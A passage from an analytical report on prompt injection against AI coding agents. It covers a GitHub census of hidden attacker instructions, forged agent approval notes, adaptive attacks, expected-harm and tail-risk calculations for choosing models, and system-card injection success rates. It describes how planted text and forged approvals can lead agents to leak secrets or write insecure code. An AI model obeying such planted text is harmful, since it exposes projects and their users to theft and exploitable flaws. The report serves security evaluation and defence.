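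Some attacks on GitHub also involved no AI. While reviewing their findings, Nakibly and Babo set aside 30 items in which someone had tried to insert a command into a project's automatic build scripts. They weren't searching for such attacks, so there may be many more.

Attackers who don't care who their victims are can also exploit accidental flaws. As long as these easier methods work, few criminals have a reason to develop a harder one.

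But known incidents may misrepresent what attackers do. Malware that contacts an unfamiliar server can set off an alarm, while a planted vulnerability looks like an ordinary mistake, even in the Vibe Security Radar's records. Attackers could therefore have planted some vulnerabilities undetected, although nothing suggests they have done so on a large scale.

### Why the attacks could become more common

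People write hidden instructions when they have something to gain. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found them in about 1% of real CVs, far more often than on GitHub. An applicant can add a line in seconds and may get an interview. Planting a vulnerability takes more work and the reward is less certain, but the reward grows as agents write more of the software that handles money and personal data.

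Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work with agents of their own. Some attackers on GitHub already study their targets. Nine of the 43 attacks named tools or output settings that appear only in the target project's configuration, so the attacker must have read it first.

Better defences could also push attackers towards insecure code. Nakibly and Babo advise projects not to give secrets or unnecessary powers to agents that read strangers' reports. Following this advice would stop many of the thefts in their census. But a coding agent must be able to change code, so an attacker who can no longer steal a token could still try to influence what the agent writes. Human review and testing would then be the main obstacles, and a subtle vulnerability is more likely to pass them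 than a suspicious command.

Attackers would change their wording too, and Nasr and colleagues have shown that defences that stop known attacks often fail against new ones designed to beat them. If more projects remove hidden comments, attackers can write visible text that resembles ordinary technical advice, like the text in the Codex file. A second census of hidden text might then show fewer attacks even though attackers had only switched to visible text.

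Attackers could also forge the hidden notes that projects leave for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such notes that record an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment on a project could post a similar note, and an agent that doesn't check who posted it might accept it. A forged approval could then help insecure code get past a review. The researchers saw no attacker copy a project's real notes, and they didn't test whether agents would accept a forgery.

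Even if the rate of attacks stays the same, their number will increase with traffic. At one attack per 3.3 million items, the 29.4 million issues and pull requests of September 2026 would contain about nine. Monthly traffic had grown by 55% since June. If it kept growing at that pace for a year, the same attack rate would produce about 50 attacks a month.

For insecure code, the easier alternatives better explain what attackers are doing now. But they are a poor basis for predicting the next few years, because companies are trying to close them off and attackers would need little new equipment to switch.

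### What repeated counts could settle

Nakibly and Babo have released their search tool, so other researchers could repeat the census. To check for a trend, they should use the complete crawl and leave out GH Archive, whose coverage varies. Apart from the June cluster, the crawl contained 21 attacks in four months. If the rate doubled, another crawl of the same size would contain about 42, and researchers would have a good chance of distinguishing that increase from luck. They probably couldn't detect a 50% rise, and single months contain too few attacks to compare.

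Requests for insecure code are harder to track. If one census finds a single case, the next one of the same size would have to find about eight before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase. A clear trend might take years to emerge, unless attackers adopted the method quickly. Researchers could learn more by searching where such attacks are most likely, including visible bug reports, instruction files and code examples. They should also record whether each attacker wanted secrets, an approval or a flaw in the code, since a single total would hide a shift from one to another.

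Estimates of how often adversarial prompts occur should count old attacks as well as new ones. Khodayari and colleagues report that 66% of the affected web pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction in that copy. This figure may overstate how long instructions last, because it leaves out pages whose owners had removed theirs before October 2025. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the pages' main content had gone. A researcher could measure how long attacks last, and how many agents read them in that time, by following a fixed set of pages or bug reports.

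Each time researchers count attacks again, they should also replay them on the models that projects are using by then. They would run every attack several times, let the agent finish its work, and then check the code for vulnerabilities. Replaying the original 43 attacks alongside the new ones would help show whether models had become more resistant or attackers more skilful.

Counting the adversarial comments that plug-ins insert requires a different method, and only the companies that run coding assistants are well placed to do it. They could look for comments that recur in many of one developer's requests but not in the developer's own files, then publish how many developers and requests were affected. Marketplaces could also publish how many people had installed each malicious plug-in before its removal.

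## How to weigh frequency against harm in a security evaluation

Better counts would show how often attackers try to get insecure code, but a buyer choosing a model would still have to decide how much each success matters. A thousand insecure scripts that no stranger can reach may do less damage than one insecure payment page. Expected harm combines frequency and damage in one sum:

$$H = \sum_i f_i\, r_i\, d_i$$

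For each kind of input i, f is its frequency, r is the failure rate and d is the average damage per failure. Suppose one request in ten is for a database query, the model writes 20% of these queries insecurely, and each insecure query does $10 of damage on average. These ordinary queries add 20 cents per request to the sum (0.1 × 0.2 × $10). Suppose also that one request in a million contains planted text, which works 80% of the time and does $50,000 of damage each time it works. That adds 4 cents per request.

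Testers can measure r, and researchers have begun to count f, but the buyer has to estimate d.

### What makes one insecure program worse than another

The pasted database query is more dangerous in a shop's search box than in a script on one person's laptop. If it is in a library that other programmers install, every program that uses the library may have the flaw too.

The damage also depends on what the program has permission to do. A careful shop gives its search page a database account that can only read the product list, so an attacker who exploits the query can read only that list. If the page uses the administrator's account, the attacker can copy or delete the customer records. The model wrote the same line of code in both cases, so a tester who sees only that line can't estimate the damage.

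A flaw that developers find quickly does little harm. An SQL query that pastes in a customer's search text fails as soon as someone searches for O'Reilly, because the apostrophe ends the string early, and someone may fix it within days. But a page that doesn't check whether an invoice belongs to the customer opening it still works for every honest customer, so the mistake may last for years.

An attacker who planted a flaw doesn't have to look for it, which could raise the average damage d. We can write d as the chance that the flaw survives until release, times the chance that an attacker then exploits it, times the loss if one does. Suppose half of accidental flaws survive, attackers exploit 1.3% of those (the share Joos reported for vulnerabilities found with AI help), and each break-in costs $100,000. Then d is $650. If half of planted flaws also survive and attackers exploit all of them,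 d is $50,000, about 77 times as much. If planted flaws are harder to spot and 80% survive, the ratio rises to about 123. If half survive but only one in ten of those ends up in a program that the attacker can reach, the ratio falls to about 8.

### What CVSS, EPSS and CISA's catalogue measure

Companies have a similar problem with the software they already run. They learn of more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so they have to rank them. FIRST, an American non-profit, maintains two tools for ranking them, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, maintains a third.

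The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. The affected product's maker usually assigns a Base score, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes this score as a reasonable worst case on a system with no extra protection. The calculation assumes that attackers have a working exploit unless the customer adds information about actual threats, but only 3–5% of published vulnerabilities have a known exploit. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) therefore warns that a Base score measures severity, not risk.

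Customers can adjust a CVSS score to fit their own systems. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a device over the network scores 9.3, or 8.7 if the device is behind a firewall. The firewall may keep out nearly everyone on the internet, yet the score falls by only about 6%. CVSS scores are therefore a poor substitute for d. According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the CVSS equation only approximates a ranking by severity and cannot combine the scores of several vulnerabilities.

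The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes a new estimate for each known vulnerability every day. A company can combine these probabilities. If it has 100 vulnerabilities, each with an independent 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that attackers will try to exploit at least one. The estimates don't account for the damage an attack would do or the company's own defences. Version 5 was due in June 2026, and Empirical Security, which helped create EPSS, claims a 23% improvement over the previous version in *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

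CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already tried to use. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attacks count as exploitation, even those on decoy computers set up to attract attackers, but researchers' demonstrations don't. Defenders miss some attacks, and NIST has proposed another measure, which, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), estimates how likely attackers are to have already used a given vulnerability.

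In June 2026, CISA began requiring federal agencies to consider several of these factors together. *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the repair deadline on whether the public can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. Agencies have three days to repair a flaw that meets at least three of the criteria, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency only 1% of vulnerabilities had this deadline, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

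None of these tools can rate a language model directly, because each starts from a known vulnerability in a particular product. EPSS and CISA's catalogue cover only vulnerabilities with a CVE number, and a flaw in a search page that a model writes for one shop will probably never get one. FIRST can't offer a simple calculator for scoring vulnerabilities without a number, because EPSS uses hundreds of variables. The tools also don't show how often a model will produce a flaw, or how often attackers will try to make it do so.

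Testers could still borrow CISA's questions. For each benchmark task, they could record whether strangers could reach the finished program, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. An insecure login page would then count for more than an insecure script that renames photos.

### Choosing between two models

Imagine a company choosing between two models, A and B. On tasks where a security mistake is possible, they write insecure code at these rates:

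| | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with an attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 80% |
| Model B | 25% | 30% |

A company that judges models by the worst prompt will pick B, and one that judges them by ordinary prompts will pick A. To compare expected harm, the company needs two more numbers. Let q be the share of these tasks in which the prompt contains an attacker's text, and let k be the damage from an attacked failure divided by the damage from an ordinary one. If an ordinary failure does one unit of damage, the expected harm per task is

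$$H_A = 0.20(1-q) + 0.80\,qk \qquad H_B = 0.25(1-q) + 0.30\,qk$$

B is better when the harm it avoids under attack, 0.50qk, is greater than the extra harm it does the rest of the time, 0.05(1−q). Dividing both by 0.50(1−q) gives

$$\frac{qk}{1-q} > 0.1$$

If attacked failures are no worse than ordinary ones (k = 1), B is better only if attackers reach more than one task in 11. The table shows how large k must be for B to be better when attacks are rarer. Its last column assumes that an ordinary failure costs $10 on average, since most insecure programs never cause any loss.

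| Share of tasks attacked (q) | B is better if k is above | Average cost of an attacked failure at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 3.3 million | 330,000 | $3.3 million |

The last row uses Nakibly and Babo's rate of hidden attacks, which is per GitHub item rather than per coding task, so it only illustrates what a very low q would imply.

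At k = 77, the ratio from the earlier calculation, B is better if attackers reach more than about one task in 770. At k = 8, B is better only if they reach more than about one in 80.

The company should also allow for errors in the measured rates. If it tests each model on 1,000 independent programs with ordinary prompts, the 5-point gap between A and B has a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 8.7 points. The threshold of 0.1 could then be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.17. The plausible values of q cover a much wider range than this sixfold one, so the company would usually learn more from studying attacks than from repeating the ordinary tests.

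### Giving more weight to bad years

Expected harm is an average, so a small loss every year and a rare disaster count the same if they add up to the same total over time. But attacks tend to come in bursts. A malicious plug-in may affect nobody for years and then thousands of developers in one day. The losses from that day might put a company out of business even if it could survive the average loss.

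Suppose that mistakes on ordinary prompts cost the company $2.0 million a year with A and $2.5 million with B. Each year also carries a 1% chance of a burst of attacks through the coding assistant, which would cost another $50 million with A or $10 million with B. The average yearly loss is $2.5 million for A (2.0 + 0.01 × 50) and $2.6 million for B (2.5 + 0.01 × 10), so A is slightly cheaper. But in a year with such attacks, the company loses $52 million with A and $12.5 million with B.

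Value at risk, a common measure in finance, would not show this difference. At the 99% level, it is the smallest amount that losses do not exceed in at least 99% of years. That is $2.0 million for A and $2.5 million for B, which excludes losses from the campaign because it happens in the remaining 1% of years.

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in those worst years. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000), the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev showed how to calculate it as a minimum:

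$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L) = \min_c\left(c + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\big]\right)$$

L is the year's loss, α is 0.99 for the worst 1% of years, and c is a trial threshold. For A, if c is $2 million, losses exceed it by $50 million in 1% of years and don't exceed it in the rest, so the average excess is $0.5 million. Multiplying that by 100 and adding c gives $52 million, and no other c gives a smaller result. For B, the result is $12.5 million.

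A company can also weigh both the average loss and the loss in bad years. In this example, B becomes the better choice once the worst 1% of years gets more than about 0.25% of the weight. B costs $0.1 million a year more on average, like an insurance premium, and reduces the loss in a bad year by $39.5 million.

This rule still depends on how likely a campaign is, as the next table shows. Losses are in millions of dollars.

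| Yearly chance of a campaign | Average loss, A | Average loss, B | Worst 1% of years, A | Worst 1% of years, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 52 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 52 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.05 | 2.51 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.005 | 2.501 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

If the chance of a campaign is 1 in 1,000 a year, only a tenth of the worst 1% of years contain one, so the average loss in those years falls to $7.0 million for A. A company that looks only at average losses should switch from A to B when the chance of a campaign exceeds 1 in 80. A company that looks only at the worst 1% of years should switch when it exceeds 1 in 8,000. A company that judges models by the worst case would choose B however small the chance.

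### When caution is worth paying for

The premium is worth paying if a bad year could ruin the company. With $20 million in reserve, it could survive a campaign with B but not with A. A company with $2 billion could absorb either loss, and might prefer A because it costs half a million dollars less in every year without a campaign.

The case for caution is also stronger when many victims would suffer at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of a campaign. If the campaigns are independent, the insurer will usually pay for two or fewer a year, and for five or more less than once in 200 years. But if all the companies use the same model and one attack reaches them all, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying for 100 campaigns in one year. Schneier makes the same distinction when he compares fires and floods. A provider with millions of users should therefore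 be more cautious about shared failures than each user needs to be.

The people who choose a model may also not be the ones harmed by its insecure code. A shop might accept a small chance of a disaster because its own losses are limited, while its customers would suffer most of the harm from stolen data. The shop's willingness to take that risk is then a poor reason to choose model A.

Caution can be misleading, however, when probabilities are very small. Take q = 1 in 3.3 million, where B is better only if k is above 330,000, and suppose that a few attacked failures lead to a billion-dollar disaster. If one in 1,000 does, the average damage is at least $1 million, which makes k about 100,000 when an ordinary failure costs $10, so A is still better. If one in 100 does, k is about a million and B is better. No existing data could distinguish one in 100 from one in 1,000, so the choice would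 depend on a guess.

Ordinary flaws can also lead to disasters. If one ordinary insecure program in a million caused a billion-dollar loss, the average ordinary failure would cost $1,010 instead of $10. If one attacked failure in 100 is a disaster, k would then fall from a million to about 9,900, and A would be better again. This is a reason to distrust calculations that include a catastrophe for only one of the models. An evaluator who adds one should explain how it could happen and consider whether an accidental flaw could have the same result.

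### When nobody knows how often attacks happen

Nobody knows q, and it can change as soon as attackers find a prompt that works, but the company only needs to know whether q is above or below the point where its decision would change. If k is about 100, that point is one attack per 1,000 tasks. A company that believes q is between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million can choose A without narrowing the range further. If it believes q is between one in 100 and one in 10,000, it needs more evidence or a way to make the choice matter less.

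A company can also estimate how long its decision is likely to hold. A q of one in 3.3 million would take about 12 years to reach one in 1,000 if it doubled every year, and about three and a half years if it grew tenfold every year. In either case, a company on a one-year contract could choose A now and decide in advance what evidence would make it switch. A manufacturer that builds a model into a device and can't replace the model for ten years would have to plan for a much higher q.

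Attackers may also target companies that use A more often, because their text works on A 80% of the time and on B only 30%. If they would reach one task in 1,000 with A but only one in 10,000 with B, then B is better whenever k is above about 65, instead of 100. An estimate of q made when most companies used a more resistant model could therefore be too low for a company that switches to a weaker one.

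The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence that q is zero. FIRST has the same problem with EPSS, since defenders either see an attack or don't know whether one happened. It therefore leaves recent sightings out of its daily predictions. When it tried including past attacks, the model gave very low scores to vulnerabilities that nobody had seen attackers use. An evaluator who sets q to zero because no one has reported planted flaws in code would make the same mistake. Tail forecasts don't solve this problem, because they don't predict how many people will decide to attack.

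### A guard that pays for itself

Sometimes a company can make its decision without estimating q. Suppose it already uses A, and its security team wants to switch to B because of A's 80% failure rate under attack. It could instead keep A and have a second model review each program before the developer accepts it. Suppose a review catches 70% of flaws, whether accidental or planted, which is about the share that Sun and colleagues' agents found in their own vulnerable code. If developers fix those flaws, the rates of remaining flaws are:

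| | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with an attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| A without review | 20% | 80% |
| B without review | 25% | 30% |
| A with review | 6% | 24% |
| B with review | 7.5% | 9% |

A with review has lower rates than B without review in both columns, so it does less harm for every value of q and k.

The review may be worth its cost even if nobody attacks. At 5 cents per review, checking 100 programs costs $5 and catches 14 of A's 20 accidental flaws, or about 36 cents per flaw. False alarms can cost more than the reviews. If the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the 80 secure programs and a developer spends $5 worth of time on each alarm, the total rises to $45, or about $3.20 per flaw, which is still less than the $10 cost of an ordinary failure in the example. At a false alarm rate of 40%, the cost would be nearly $12 per flaw, and the company would need to know something about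 attacks to justify the review.

Once the company has a reviewer, it could also review B's code. If it reviews both models' code, the threshold for qk/(1−q) is 0.1 again, because review removes the same share of flaws everywhere. But every difference between the models is now 70% smaller, so switching might not be worth the effort.

Planted flaws may be harder to catch than accidental ones. A with review is still better than B without review at every q and k as long as the reviewer catches at least 62.5% of planted flaws. If the reviewer caught none, B would be better when qk/(1−q) exceeds 0.38. That threshold is still higher than it would be without review, because the reviewer would remove accidental flaws. Where possible, the reviewer should see the finished program without the planted text, since text that misled the first model might mislead the second.

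Other safeguards reduce the number of attacks that reach the model. If stripping hidden comments stopped 90% of attacks, the break-even k at one attack per 1,000 tasks would rise from 100 to about 1,000. That would make A a safer choice, but the company would still need to estimate how many attackers would switch to visible text.

### How system cards report prompt injection

To use these calculations, a buyer needs to know how often a model fails under attack. Developers often publish a system card, a report on how they tested a new model, and several cards from 2026 include results for prompt injection. These results depend heavily on how many tries the attacker had. The table includes Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, for comparison.

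| Model and test | Tries | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 100 | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% |
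| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | 15 | 20.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The rest come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's system card.

If a card gives only the success rate for a single try, a buyer can't work out how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If 100 tries against Opus 4.5 had been independent, with a 4.7% chance each, the attacker would have succeeded at least once 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, probably because some tasks were much easier to attack than others.

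The skill of the attacker matters as much as the number of tries. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, while an automated attacker that adapted its attacks succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts against Opus 4.8, a later model. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to mislead, the attacker may have improved, or the tasks may have changed. A buyer would need to know whether the attacker saw the model's replies, practised on the same model and knew about its safeguards. Anthropic's cards separate some of these conditions. The Sonnet 5 card, for example, covers outside testers, adaptive attackers and a live contest that pays people for successful attacks.

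Safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, a cut of about 70%. But when an attacker had 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer, safeguards reduced the success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%. An evaluator who wants to know how well safeguards work against persistent attackers should therefore measure the success rate after many attempts.

These conditions easily get lost when others repeat the figures. A summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026) lists 2.09% as the coding rate for Opus 4.8 without mentioning safeguards beside it. The Decoder presents the three rates for Opus 4.5 as results of a general prompt injection test, while VentureBeat presents the same numbers as results for coding. A company comparing coding assistants could choose wrongly if it relied on either article alone.

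A system can still be vulnerable when no attack succeeds in testing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations in which people use browser agents, such attacks could still succeed in as many as 2.3% of those situations, at 95% confidence. In real use, attackers will look for scenarios outside the sample.

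A company also can't simply use these percentages as the failure rates of A and B under attack, because they mostly measure harmful actions by an agent, not insecure programs.

### Whether to combine the results in one score

An evaluator with both rates could publish a single score, using the expected-harm formula with fixed values of q and k. This would help small companies that have no security team to weigh the results. Buyers who get a long list of rates will often rely on just one anyway, perhaps the one in the vendor's advertisement. A published formula at least shows how the evaluator weighted failures under ordinary and adversarial prompts, so others can object to the weights.

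No single set of weights suits every buyer. Suppose attackers reach one task in 1,000 (q = 0.001). For a hobbyist with k = 10, the expected harm per task is about 0.21 with A and 0.25 with B, so A is better. For a bank with k = 1,000, it is about 1.00 with A and 0.55 with B, so B is much better. A score that used the hobbyist's weights would lead the bank to the wrong model. It would also become outdated when q changed, even if the models stayed the same.

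A single score also lets developers hide a serious weakness behind a small improvement. With the hobbyist's weights, a rise in the failure rate under attack from 30% to 80% adds only 0.005 to the expected harm. A developer could offset this by reducing the ordinary failure rate by half a percentage point. A buyer who saw only the score wouldn't know that the model had become much easier to attack.

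Analysts who use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) publish each score with a short string of codes that records their judgements, and customers can change some of the codes to fit their own systems. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, points out that there are thousands of possible strings but only 101 possible scores, so very different vulnerabilities often get the same score.

Evaluators of code models could similarly publish how often each type of weakness appears under ordinary and adversarial prompts, with and without safeguards and for several numbers of tries, along with a calculator in which buyers enter their own q and k. The calculator could supply default values for buyers who have no estimates, and show how far each value would have to change before another model became the better choice.
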